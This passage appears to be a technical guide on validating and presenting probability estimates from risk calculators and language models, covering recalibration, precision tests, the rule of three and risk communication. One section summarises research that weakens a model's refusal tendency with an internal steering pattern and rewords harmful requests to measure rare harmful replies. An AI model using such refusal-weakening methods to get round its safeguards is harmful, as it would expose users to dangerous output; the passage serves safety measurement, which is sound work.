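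A hospital that uses another hospital's correction runs the same risk. If the two hospitals differ only in how common the disease is, the base-rate formula from the section on rebalanced data can adjust the correction without individual patients' outcomes. Otherwise, the hospital has to fit its own correction.

Changing the model can also invalidate a correction, even if the new model is better in other respects. In the study by Li and colleagues, Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1 on the later questions (95% interval 0.001 to 0.017). On 34 questions about geopolitics, the score rose from 0.102 to 0.229. Anyone who had corrected Opus 4.1's forecasts would have had to start again. Users should record the exact model version with every estimate and treat an update as a new system until enough outcomes are known. The same applies to switching from single runs to averages or adding a search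 tool.

Correcting a system that is already well calibrated can make it worse, especially when there are few outcomes, because the fit picks up chance errors. The Qwen model trained to forecast had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.046 on the similar questions, and Platt scaling raised it to 0.061. If the interval for the slope includes 1 and the interval for the intercept includes 0, it is usually better to leave the estimates uncorrected and collect more data.

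Refitting is most dangerous when the warnings have changed the outcomes it uses. In the earlier example, weekly visits from a nurse halved the return rate of patients with a stated risk of 60%. A routine correction would therefore lower their stated risk to 30%. If the hospital sent nurses only to patients above 50%, these patients would no longer get visits, and about 60 of the next 100 would return. To avoid this, the hospital must either fit the correction on otherwise similar patients who received no visits or include the visits in the model.

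## Testing whether the digits and the very small values are justified

A fitted correction can make a number look more exact than it is. For the hospital's heart failure software, Platt scaling turns a stated risk of 90% into 74.6%, although data from the 100 patients at that level only showed that the real rate was between 60% and 78%. Some tests can detect unjustified digits without new outcome data, and a buyer can run them in an afternoon.

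### Repeating the question

Suppose a bank asks a language model, in ten separate conversations, for the chance that a particular applicant will default. The answers are 12, 15, 15, 18, 20, 15, 12, 15, 25 and 15%. Their mean is 16.2% and their standard deviation is 3.9 percentage points. Dividing 3.9 by the square root of 10 gives the standard error of the mean, 1.2 points, so a 95% interval for the model's average answer runs from about 13% to 19%. Reporting "16.2%" would therefore be too precise, and "about 15%" would be fair.

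More runs narrow the interval, but slowly. The bank would need about 60 runs to know the model's average answer to within one percentage point, and about 23,500 to know it to within 0.05 points, the precision the decimal implies. Even then, the decimal would describe the model's average answer and not the applicant's risk, because a model can answer 15% every time for someone whose risk is 40%.

If the bank normally asks only once, the standard deviation matters more than the standard error. With a rule to reject anyone at 20% or above, the bank would have rejected this applicant on two of the ten runs.

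Identical answers don't establish that the digits are justified. Software will usually repeat an answer if it always picks the most probable next token or stores old answers. A model whose estimate varies between 13% and 17% may also round to 15% each time. The bank should therefore run the test with the settings its staff will use, and then again with more randomness.

A clinical calculator gives the same answer to the same inputs every time, so repeating a calculation doesn't test its precision. Instead, the calculator's developer can refit the model on random resamples of the original patients and see how much one person's estimated risk changes.

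### Rewording the question

To see how much the answer depends on the wording, which repeating the same question can't show, the bank can write five versions of its question that mean the same thing. It could list the facts in another order, for example, or ask how many of 100 such applicants would default. Suppose it asks each version ten times and gets averages of 16, 12, 22, 15 and 10%.

The five averages, one for each version of the question, have a standard deviation of 4.6 points. Random variation between runs explains little of that, because it gives each average a standard error of only about 1.2 points. Asking each version 1,000 times would hardly bring the averages closer together. The bank needs to try more wordings, and until it does, it can't justify an estimate more precise than "10% to 20%".

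The new versions of the question have to keep the event the same, so "miss a payment" can't replace "default". For small risks, the unit is worth changing too. A model that answers "0.1%" to one version and "50 in a million" to another has given estimates that differ by a factor of 20.

### Checking the answers against one another

Without knowing what will happen, a buyer can check whether a model's estimates obey the rules of probability. For example, the probabilities that an event will and will not happen must add up to 100%. The two questions need separate conversations, because otherwise the model may subtract its first answer from 100%.

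| Rule | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | Default 15%, no default 85% | 15% and 70% |
| Outcomes that exclude one another and cover every possibility add up to 100% | On time 70%, late 15%, default 15% | 70%, 30% and 25% |
| A longer period can't carry less risk | 15% in one year, 22% in two | 15% and 11% |
| The overall risk is the weighted average of the groups' risks | 10% if employed, 35% if not, one in five unemployed, 15% overall | The same, but 25% overall |

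Language models often break these rules. Yuan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write questions related to each of their forecasting questions, then put every question to GPT-5.1 separately. When GPT-5.1's probabilities for an event and its negation were added, the squared difference from 100% averaged 0.047, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 22 percentage points. For sets of three or more exclusive outcomes, the average squared difference was 0.224, or a typical gap of about 47 points. GPT-5.1 did better on nested events, such as winning by at least 5% and winning by at least 1%, where the average violation was 1.9 points per neighbouring pair, counting correctly ordered pairs as zero.

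Squaring gives large gaps a lot of weight. The average could have been about the same if GPT-5.1 had misread one negated question in 20 and been perfectly consistent on the rest. A buyer should therefore look at the individual pairs. Frequent gaps of 10 or 20 points mean that even whole percentages are too precise, while a few huge gaps suggest that the model sometimes misreads the question.

The negation test can also improve a forecast. If a system states *a* for an event and *b* for its negation, the second answer implies a chance of 1 − *b* for the event. The sum of the two answers differs from 100% by *d* = *a* + *b* − 1. Replacing the first answer with the midpoint of *a* and 1 − *b*, and the second with 100% minus that midpoint, lowers their average Brier score by exactly *d*²/4, whether or not the event happens. With answers of 15% and 70%, the midpoint is 22.5% and the score falls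 by 0.0056. The same step would have lowered GPT-5.1's score by about 0.012 on average.

That gain is for both questions combined, and the forecast the user cares about may improve less or even get worse. When Yuan and colleagues moved all the forecasts by the smallest amount that made them consistent, the Brier score on the original questions improved by only 2.8%. To explain why, they give the example of a candidate with forecasts of a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest repair changes both forecasts to 45%. If the true chances were 40% and 30%, the repair makes the second forecast more accurate but the first, which was right, less accurate.

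Consistency doesn't prove accuracy either. A program that answers 50% to every question and to its negation passes the first test. When Yuan and colleagues asked a language model not trained for the task to reconcile the forecasts, it produced a fully consistent set whose Brier score was 4% worse. Averaging ten runs reduced the violations by 42% to 53%, and a model they trained to reconcile forecasts reduced them by 82% to 90%. Both of these methods also improved accuracy, and Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Passing a consistency test is therefore only weak evidence that the digits are accurate, though failing one is a good reason to distrust them.

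### Testing the digits against outcomes

Testing a digit by comparing cases whose estimates differ only in that digit takes even more outcomes than detecting a one-point error. A hospital needs about 10,500 patients at each estimate to tell 15% from 16%, and about a million at each to tell 15.0% from 15.1%.

An easier test is to make all the forecasts less precise at once and see whether the overall score gets worse. Friedman and colleagues did this by rounding, but rounding gives erratic results in small samples. For example, if a forecaster says 72% and the event happens, rounding to 75% improves the score by luck.

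The pseudonymous writer niplav (2023), in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, therefore proposes adding noise instead:

1. Convert every forecast to log-odds.
2. Add a random amount to each, drawn evenly from a band of a chosen width around zero.
3. Convert the results back to probabilities and compute the average log score.
4. Repeat this many times and average the scores.
5. Widen the band until the score is noticeably worse than the original one. niplav uses a difference of 0.01.

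Working in log-odds keeps the noise from swamping forecasts near 0% or 100%.

niplav found widths of 1.19 for forecasts from Metaculus, 1.32 for the site PredictionBook, and 1.28 and 1.50 for the markets and surveys of the Good Judgment Project. A width of 1.2 moves a forecast of 10% to anywhere between about 6% and 17%. It is tempting to conclude that finer distinctions than this are worthless.

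The method is unreliable in small samples, as niplav acknowledges. On a set of four forecasts, five repetitions gave widths from 1.20 to 1.37, even with 1,000 random draws each. The limit of 0.01 is also arbitrary, and a stricter one would give a narrower band.

There is a more basic problem, which more data can't fix. If *L* is the stated log-odds and *y* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the log loss is

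ln(1 + e^*L*) − *yL*.

The noise averages zero, so it leaves the average of the second term unchanged and raises only the first term, which doesn't contain the outcome. For a forecast of 80%, moving the log-odds up or down by 0.6 at random adds 0.029 to the expected log loss whether or not the event happens. So if two forecasters state the same numbers, they get the same width, even if one invented the decimals and the other's are all correct. The test measures how much an extra error of a given size would raise the expected log loss, and can't show whether the existing digits contain information.

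Shuffling the stated risks tests whether their exact digits are justified. The hospital groups the patients whose stated risks lie between, say, 10% and 20%, shuffles those risks among them at random, and computes the Brier score again. If higher stated risks in the group go with more events, the score gets worse on average, by twice the covariance between the stated risks and the outcomes. If the stated risks are unrelated to the outcomes, the expected change is zero.

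Suppose 400 patients have a stated risk of 12% and another 400 have a stated risk of 18%. If both figures are right, randomly shuffling them among the 800 patients raises the Brier score by about 0.0018 on average. If 15% of each group have the event, shuffling doesn't change the score on average. The hospital can shuffle 1,000 times and check whether the original assignment scores better than 95% of the shuffled ones. With 800 patients, this test would detect the six-point difference about three times in four. Shuffling among patients whose stated risks span only one percentage point would test the decimals, but it would need far more patients, so a negative result in a small sample doesn't prove that the decimals carry no information.

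### The dispute over rounding

Removing digits that fail these tests seems natural. niplav gives the example of Omar, an imaginary forecaster who puts the chance of a North Korean missile test at 24.566%, although his forecasts of 5% and 15% come true equally often. His decimals make readers think he did more work than he did.

The case against rounding is that it always loses information. A forecaster who can't reliably tell a 12% risk from a 13% risk may still pick the higher one slightly more than half the time, and rounding both to 10% throws that information away. The error grows when people multiply estimates. If a risk model multiplies five factors of 12%, rounding each to 10% first makes the result about 60% too low.

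On this view, the remedy is to keep the estimate and add how far new evidence could move it, which is sometimes called the estimate's **resilience**. A forecaster might say "12%, but with another day of research I would expect to move by about six points". The chance of heads for an ordinary coin and the chance that an unfamiliar drug works might both be 50%. Rounding both to "about even" hides the fact that a small trial could move the drug estimate to 10% or 90%, while a few more tosses would hardly move the coin estimate.

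Resilience matters for deciding whether to wait. If a clinic treats patients at 8% risk or above and has to decide today, it will treat a patient with a 12% estimate whether that estimate is firm or shaky. If the clinic can order another test first, the test could change the decision if a plausible result would lower the estimate to 6%. If no result could lower it below 11%, the clinic would treat the patient anyway and the test would waste money.

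Statements about resilience are also testable. A bank can record a model's estimate before and after it adds an applicant's full credit file, and compare the actual changes with the predicted ones. The changes should roughly cancel out over many applicants. If new evidence raises the estimates on average, they were too low to begin with.

Both sides are partly right, because they mostly have different uses in mind. Calculations should use unrounded values, since extra digits are easy to store. But a reader who sees only the final number can't tell which digits to ignore, so an unsupported decimal is misleading. The argument for keeping digits is also weaker for language models than for people, because it assumes that the fine distinctions contain some information. The more detailed prompts described earlier gave more distinct values but a worse ranking.

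### Asking for a range

Another option is to ask the model for a range of probabilities rather than a single one. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) propose prompts for this in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*. They ask the model about both its uncertainty over which answer is right and its uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. They argue that methods designed for single probabilities fail systematically, for example when a question is ambiguous, and report that their method describes a model's uncertainty more faithfully.

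An imprecise probability has a lower and an upper limit, such as 10% and 30%. One classic interpretation treats the limits as prices for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Someone with this range would buy the ticket for up to 10 cents and sell it for 30 cents or more, but would neither buy nor sell at prices in between. They don't have to consider 20% more plausible than 12%.

Such a range can help with decisions. With a treatment threshold of 8%, a range of 10% to 30% supports treatment, while a range of 5% to 30% means the model's estimate can't settle whether to treat. But a range can have as little basis as a single number. A hospital can check this by grouping the patients given a range of 10% to 30% and seeing whether the share who had the event falls within it. A model that always gives 0% to 100% would pass this check, so a supplier should report the average width of the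 ranges too.

### Simulated experts in AI risk models

Ranges matter most where there are no outcomes to check estimates against. Researchers who estimate the harm AI systems might do in future face this problem, and some now use language models in place of human experts.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a scenario, such as a cyberattack carried out with AI help, into parameters like the number of attackers and the chance that each step succeeds. It links each parameter to a test of what AI systems can do, and experts estimate the parameter's value at different levels of AI ability. Each expert first answers alone, giving a best guess and an interval, and then the group discusses the answers and revises them. This is a version of the Delphi method, which analysts of nuclear safety and other rare disasters have long used. In the simulated version, language models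 answer in place of the experts.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares experts simulated by language models with nine human specialists, who gave two rounds of estimates for one risk model. The two groups agreed closely on probabilities but less on quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, where the simulated experts' estimates of AI's effect were often much smaller. Their estimates of the total risk were also lower, and the gap widened as the tasks used to measure AI ability became harder. The simulated estimates were less uncertain than the human ones, especially for more capable AI systems.

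Nothing in the comparison suggests that the language models' narrower ranges reflect greater knowledge. The human experts disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 100% and a number of attackers has no such limit. They also differed widely in how sure they were of their own uncertainty. Simulated experts may not reveal such disagreement, because they are usually copies of one model with different instructions. If the errors of ten copies have a correlation of 0.8, their average is only as reliable as that of about 1.2 independent experts.

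The agreement on probabilities doesn't show that either group is right, because nobody knows the real values. Correlation would be even weaker evidence, since estimates that are all ten times too low still correlate perfectly with the real values. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls it promising that simulated experts have given estimates highly correlated with people's estimates or with known values. But *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier study in which language models rated scenarios higher on average than people did, and the two sets of ratings correlated only moderately.

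The workshop report treats human experts as the most valid source but notes that they are scarce and expensive, and that few understand both AI and the field at risk. It advises putting simulated experts through the same structured process as human ones, which seems sensible for a first draft of a risk model. The output still justifies no more digits than the widest plausible range supports, which for the quantities in these models may mean rounding to the nearest power of ten.

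### What trials without an event can show

Very small risks are hard to check even when outcomes are available, because the event may never happen during the test. Trials without an event still set an upper limit on the risk.

If the risk is *p*, the chance of no events in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the *p* for which this chance is 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the **rule of three**.

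| Trials without an event | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

Yuan and colleagues reviewed 50 of each kind of related question by hand and found none faulty. Using the exact version of the rule of three, they concluded that up to 5.82% of each kind could still be faulty. The rule of three itself gives 6%.

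A supplier who states a risk of "1 in 10,000" for a group of patients needs to test about 30,000 of them without an event to show that the risk is no higher. A hospital that treats 2,000 such patients a year would need 15 years. Testing only 10,000 isn't enough, because a true risk of 1 in 10,000 would produce no events in 37% of such tests, and a risk of 2 in 10,000 would produce none in 14%. If one event occurs among *n* patients, the upper limit on the risk rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the supplier needs about 47,000 patients.

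The limit is an upper bound, not an estimate, because seeing no events in 300 trials is compatible with both a risk of 1% and a risk of zero. The rule also requires trials that are independent and resemble real use. Asking a chatbot one question 30,000 times gives much information about how it handles that question but little about how it handles the others that users will ask.

### Estimating rare behaviour from fewer trials

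AI developers want to know how often a model does something harmful, and a model that answers millions of questions a day will regularly do even very rare things. Testing directly for such rare events is expensive. But these events happen inside a computer, so the developer, unlike the hospital, can use **importance sampling**, which means changing the conditions to make the event more common and then correcting for the change.

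Suppose a model almost always refuses a dangerous request. The developer makes a less cautious copy that gives a harmful reply half the time. For simplicity, there are only two harmful replies, A and B:

| Reply | Chance in the original | Chance in the copy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.006% | 40% | 0.00015 |
| B | 0.004% | 10% | 0.0004 |

Each reply's weight is its chance in the original divided by its chance in the copy. Of 500 replies from the copy, about 200 will be A and 50 will be B. Adding up their weights gives 200 × 0.00015 + 50 × 0.0004 = 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, which is the correct rate of harmful replies in the original. Sampling 500 replies directly from the original would probably have found no harmful ones.

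The method can fail without warning. If the copy gave reply B once in 10,000 replies, 500 samples would most likely contain no B, and the estimate would be 40% too low. The copy has to be good at producing every kind of harmful reply the original might give.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied this to five open models and 313 harmful requests. They first showed that one answer per request isn't enough. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its most probable answer, but it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them when they sampled 10,000 answers per request.

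The less cautious copies were made by adding a fixed pattern to each model's internal state that weakened its tendency to refuse. Each copy was kept close to the original, for example by letting the original finish replies that the copy had begun. The resulting estimates mostly agreed with direct sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The reported estimates include some near 1 in 10,000, made from 500 samples.

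The agreement with the direct check is convincing for rates around 1 in 1,000 but only suggestive at 1 in 10,000. The direct check used 10,000 samples per request, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce one harmful reply on average. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which the direct check found none. That removes about 37% of requests with a real rate of 1 in 10,000, and for the rest the direct check overstates the rate by more than half on average.

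Angell and colleagues report a harm rate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for one request to the model Phi-4. Checking it directly would take about 600 billion answers. For another model, Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same request was 0.0. They also had a language model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to trick the models. The most harmful rewording of this request raised the estimates to 0.15% for Phi-4 and 14% for Qwen. A Phi-4 user who words the request a little differently may therefore face a risk millions of times higher than the reported one, so the second digit in 5.0 is meaningless.

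Labelling mistakes also limit how small a rate can be reliably measured. Angell and colleagues used a language model to judge which replies were harmful. If such a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, a model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 will appear to have a rate of about 11 in 10,000, and taking more samples will not correct the error.

### Reaching the event in stages

Importance sampling of this kind needs access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that needs only prompts and replies. It estimates how often a model produces an extremely long reply, which wastes computing power.

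The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 began with 1,000 random prompts, and a tenth of the replies were longer than 492 tokens. Varying the prompts behind those replies produced a new set in which every reply was at least that long, and a tenth of these exceeded 1,022 tokens. In the next set, a tenth exceeded 2,243 tokens, and in the last, 23.3% reached the target length of 6,000. The estimated probability of a reply that long is the product of these fractions, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 2.3 in 10,000. The estimate took 3,700 prompts, and direct sampling with that many would have found about one such reply.

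The prompts were strings of tokens drawn at random by a formula, not questions people ask, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the first set. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed some results by up to a factor of 100. In four comparisons with direct sampling, the average estimates fell within the expected range, but Eshra and colleagues don't claim accuracy for events much rarer than those they could check.

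### Why smaller values remain unvalidated

Validating an estimate of a very small rate requires counting events directly, over the huge number of trials that the estimation method was meant to avoid. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) comes closest to doing this. It estimates the chance, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, that a random input makes a model choose a particular next token.

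Parulekar and Liu could check the estimates against reference values because the models were tiny, with one to four layers, and earlier researchers had already run more than four billion random inputs through them. Even so, a chance of 1 in a billion produces only about four events in that many inputs, so its reference value has a standard error of about 48%. Methods that searched for inputs producing the rarest tokens often found none and returned an estimate of zero. A method that works on the model's internal states avoided zeros but tended to estimate too high. Parulekar and Liu's method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. They describe its results as diagnostic evidence, not a guarantee of safety, and nobody has shown that it works on large models.

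Another approach uses the most dangerous requests in a small test to predict the worst one in a larger set. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely each of 100 to 1,000 requests was to get a harmful answer. On a suitable scale, the researchers fitted a line to the ten highest values and extended it to predict the highest value among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time.

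These forecasts are useful for deciding whether a problem deserves attention before release, but they don't justify precise digits. If the forecast is 1 in 10,000, the true value lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 in about seven cases out of ten, so even the power of ten is uncertain. The method also assumes that future requests will resemble the tested ones, which is doubtful when attackers adapt.

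### Tiny probabilities that a model only states

All these methods measure how often a model does something, so they don't test a language model's claim that a dam has a 0.0003% chance of failing this year. Changing the model can't make the dam fail more often in a simulation, and sampling the model's answers a million times would show only how often it writes that figure.

The repetition, rewording and consistency tests still work on a very small estimate, and they are often enough to discredit it. A dam with a constant risk of 0.0003% a year has a risk of about 0.003% over ten years. If the model gives 0.0003% for one year and 0.001% for ten, at least one of its answers is wrong.

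If the number passes, the next check is how the model arrived at it. Small probabilities often come from multiplying larger ones. Suppose a dam fails only if two safety valves jam, and each jams in 1% of floods. Multiplying gives 1 in 10,000, but that assumes the valves jam independently. If debris jams the second valve in 20% of the floods that jam the first, the chance is 1 in 500. An engineer can check the 1%, and perhaps the 20%, against records far more easily than the product.

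The whole calculation may also be wrong. Suppose a model states a risk of 1 in a billion, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its reasoning contains a serious mistake. If the risk would be 1% in that case, the possibility of a mistake alone adds 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the stated risk. Anyone relying on "1 in a billion" has to show that such a mistake is extremely unlikely, and a language model's record on much easier questions makes that hard to believe.

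## Choosing how to show the number to users

A number that passes every check can still mislead people if it is displayed poorly. Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, give the example of a 55-year-old woman who looks up her ten-year risk of breast cancer on two websites. One gives 2.1% and the other gives 5.05399%. The two figures differ by more than a factor of two, so the extra decimals can hardly mean anything, yet they make the second figure look more carefully calculated.

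### Digits

Witteman and colleagues built two mock calculators for the lifetime risk of kidney cancer to find out how decimals affect readers. The 3,422 American adults who took part answered questions about real risk factors but got a random result, either 2% or a nearby figure with one, two or three decimal places. For half of the participants, the possible figures fell with each added decimal place (1.9%, 1.87%, 1.867%), and for the others they rose (2.1%, 2.13%, 2.133%). This separated the effect of the decimals from that of a slightly higher or lower risk.

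Participants rated how believable the number was and how large the risk felt. They then got a second figure from the other calculator, with a different number of decimal places. About ten minutes later, after an unrelated survey, they had to recall both figures without warning.

| Decimal places | Rated highly believable | How large the risk felt (0 to 1) | Recalled exactly | Recalled roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
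| 0 | 52% | 0.21 | 93% | 96% |
| 1 | 45% | 0.24 | 83% | 94% |
| 2 | 45% | 0.23 | 70% | 95% |
| 3 | 42% | 0.26 | 43% | 94% |

"Roughly" means within half of the true figure, so for 2% any answer from 1% to 3% counted.

The whole number was the most believable and the easiest to remember, and it made the risk feel smallest. One sentence in the paper's discussion states that more decimals made the risk feel smaller, but the results show the opposite. The falling and rising figures had similar effects, so their values don't explain why the longer numbers made the risk feel larger.

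All these effects were small except the one on exact recall, as expected, since four digits are harder to remember than one. The average believability rating fell only from 4.35 to 4.19 on a six-point scale, and the number of decimals explained less than half a percent of the variation in either rating. The effects were about the same whether or not people were good with numbers.

Precise numbers can also impress people. Witteman and colleagues cite experiments in which home buyers offered closer to the asking price when that price was more exact, and shoppers were more likely to choose a product with a battery life of "120–180 minutes" than one with "2–3 hours". This may be because people take an exact figure as a sign that someone competent has measured or calculated it.

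The second part of the kidney cancer experiment found slight evidence of this. When participants compared their two figures, 80% found them equally believable, 11% found the one with fewer decimals more believable, and 9% chose the one with more. But 20% thought the figure with more decimals was more scientific, compared with 11% for the figure with fewer. Similarly, 17% thought the figure with more decimals was more accurate, compared with 13% for the other.

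These results don't really conflict, because people can think that a longer number comes from a more scientific calculator and still find "2%" easier to believe. It also matters whether they see one number or two, since participants who saw only one rated it about equally accurate and scientific however many decimals it had. A hospital manager comparing two products side by side may therefore be impressed by decimals that do nothing for patients, which gives suppliers a reason to add them. A language model's decimals are no reason to be impressed, because it can write "12.3704%" as easily as "12%".

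Whole percentages are the best default for risks of 1% or more. Witteman and colleagues would allow one decimal when needed to show a difference between two numbers. If the repetition and rewording tests show that even whole percentages are too precise, the display should use a coarser figure. All the figures in the experiment were close to 2%, and the participants knew they were imagining a visit to a calculator, so the results are weak evidence of how a real patient would respond to "43.7%".

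For risks below 1%, which whole percentages would hide, a frequency such as "4 in 1,000" avoids the decimal but means choosing a denominator.

### Denominators

In an experiment by Yamagishi (1997), which Witteman and colleagues cite, people rated a cancer as riskier when told it "kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people" than when told it "kills 24.14 out of 100 people". The second death rate is nearly twice as high. In a similar experiment by Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994), people preferred a lottery with 5 to 9 winning draws in 100 to one with 1 in 10, although the first gave them a lower chance of winning.

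Psychologists call this ratio bias. The usual explanation is that people react to the number of deaths or winning draws, which is easy to picture, and don't adjust enough for the size of the group. Witteman and colleagues suspect that something similar made their longer numbers feel larger. Yamagishi's wording may have strengthened the effect, because 24.14 people are harder to picture than 1,286.

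Two experiments from the 1990s are weak evidence for how strongly a patient today would react to a single risk on a screen. But avoiding the problem takes almost no effort, and using one denominator throughout a table also makes the risks easier to compare. So the advice would be sound even if the effect were weaker than these experiments suggest.

If a leaflet lists side effects that occur in 3 in 10, 4 in 100 and 2 in 1,000 patients, a common denominator turns these into 300, 40 and 2 in 1,000. The best denominator is usually the smallest one that gives a whole number for the rarest risk. If one side effect occurs in 30% of patients and another in 1 in 100,000, a common denominator would require "30,000 in 100,000", which is clumsy and may sound alarming. Two separate lists would be clearer. Writing every risk as "1 in something" is a poor alternative, because readers have to remember that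 1 in 25 is a higher risk than 1 in 500.

Large counts in a risk table can mislead in the same way:

| Group | Events and people | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,240 of 10,000 | 12% |
| B | 9 of 50 | 18% |

Someone who glances at the counts may think that group A is in more danger. But readers need the counts to recognize cells with too few cases, so the designer can put the risk first, in the same unit for every row, and move the counts to a last column headed "Evidence".

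A single risk can be shown as a percentage or as a frequency such as "14 of 100". *How lay people understand and make sense of personalized disease risk information* (Damman, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2017) tested both with 16 users of the risk calculator in a Dutch national prevention programme. The calculator estimates the risk of developing heart disease, diabetes or kidney disease within seven years. Its results page shows this risk as a percentage, a frequency, a bar graph and a verbal label, along with the risk for someone of the same age without risk factors. Afterwards, participants had to fill in a blank copy of the page.

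| Part of the display | Recalled correctly |
|---|---|
| Percentage | 14 of 16 |
| Frequency | 6 of 16 |
| Verbal label | 5 of 16 |
| Advice beside the bar graph | 1 of 16 |

Eye tracking showed that many participants read the frequency two or three times, perhaps because it was hard to understand, and paid less attention to the bar graph. One woman with a 5% risk over seven years remembered it as "5 out of 7".

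The comparison puts the frequency at a slight disadvantage, since someone who has memorized "14%" doesn't need to memorize "14 of 100" as well. Remembering a number is also different from understanding it, and Damman and colleagues cite other research in which frequencies helped people understand risks. Because the study had only 16 participants, the safest conclusion is that a display should lead with the percentage and can add "about 14 of 100 people like you" below it. The time period should appear next to the event, well away from the fraction, so that other readers don't mistake seven years for the denominator.

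Even among people who remembered their percentage, some didn't accept that it applied to them. A woman with a 12% risk said she was never ill, so she didn't expect to be at risk. Others compared themselves with people their own age without being asked. A designer can support this habit by adding a comparison, such as "10% for someone your age without these risk factors".

### Words

Verbal labels caused a more serious problem in the Dutch study. The calculator describes many results as a "slightly elevated" risk, meaning somewhat higher than normal. Four participants remembered this mild warning as a reassuring "small" or "light" risk.

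Language models usually express uncertainty in words such as "unlikely". In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 such expressions, then compared the answers with a benchmark that combines 20 earlier studies of people.

The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and agreed closely with people on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most on "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Some people take this word to mean a chance near zero, and others a chance near 50%.

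The models also gave most of the other expressions somewhat higher numbers than people did. The difference was slightly larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but that could be due to chance. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their numbers would add up to 100. They add up to 85 for people and about 96 for the models.

This matters when a model describes its own estimate in words. Suppose a model uses "unlikely" for a 20% chance of side effects, and a patient takes the word to mean 15%. The patient will underestimate the risk even if the model's 20% is accurate. Petridis and colleagues conclude that readers will tend to make this mistake. They assume that a model which takes "unlikely" to mean 20% also chooses that word when its own estimate is 20%.

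They tested this assumption by giving each model a number, asking for a word or short phrase that describes it, and then asking in a separate query what number that phrase represents. Each model did this 150 times, with numbers drawn at random from 0 to 100.

| Model | Distinct numbers returned | Smallest possible average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
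| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

Some error is unavoidable, because a model with only a few phrases has to use each one for several numbers. If it returns *k* different numbers, each has to cover a stretch of the scale 100/*k* points wide. The average distance from the middle of a stretch is a quarter of its width, so the average error can't be lower than 25/*k*. A program that always answers 50 has *k* = 1 and an average error of 25. Four of the 19 models, all small, had a larger average error than that.

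An error of five percentage points is tolerable for a risk of 40% but not for one of 2%. The test also included few small numbers and no fractions of a percent. A model might well describe both 0.1% and 3% as "very unlikely", and nobody could tell which number the phrase stood for.

Asking the models for a short explanation made most of their answers more consistent, but the answers still didn't match people's. It also confused some models. In one case, GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how often anyone would type the prompt.

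The study used only one wording for each prompt, and its human benchmark was published in 1990, so people may use these words differently now. The expressions also appeared without context, and Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models assigned a higher number to the same expression when it was attached to a statement they treated as true.

A display should always include the number. If an organization wants words too, it can write a fixed list, such as "low" for risks under 5%, and have ordinary software add the label. It shouldn't let a language model choose the word. The worst arrangement is for one model to summarize a 12% risk as "unlikely" and another to convert that word back into a number.

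### Numbers for decision-makers

In survey experiments reported in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) found that numerical probabilities made national security professionals more cautious than verbal ones did. Those who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. Officials who prefer words often argue the opposite, that numbers would make decision-makers overconfident.

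The concern was justified for people who made the estimates themselves. Having to state numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were bad at estimating. The researchers think training might correct this.

These results support showing the number, because someone who reads a risk from a screen is in the same position as the decision-makers. A doctor acts as an estimator if the software asks for her own percentage before it shows the computed one. A hospital that collects such estimates should score them against outcomes and tell the doctors how they did.

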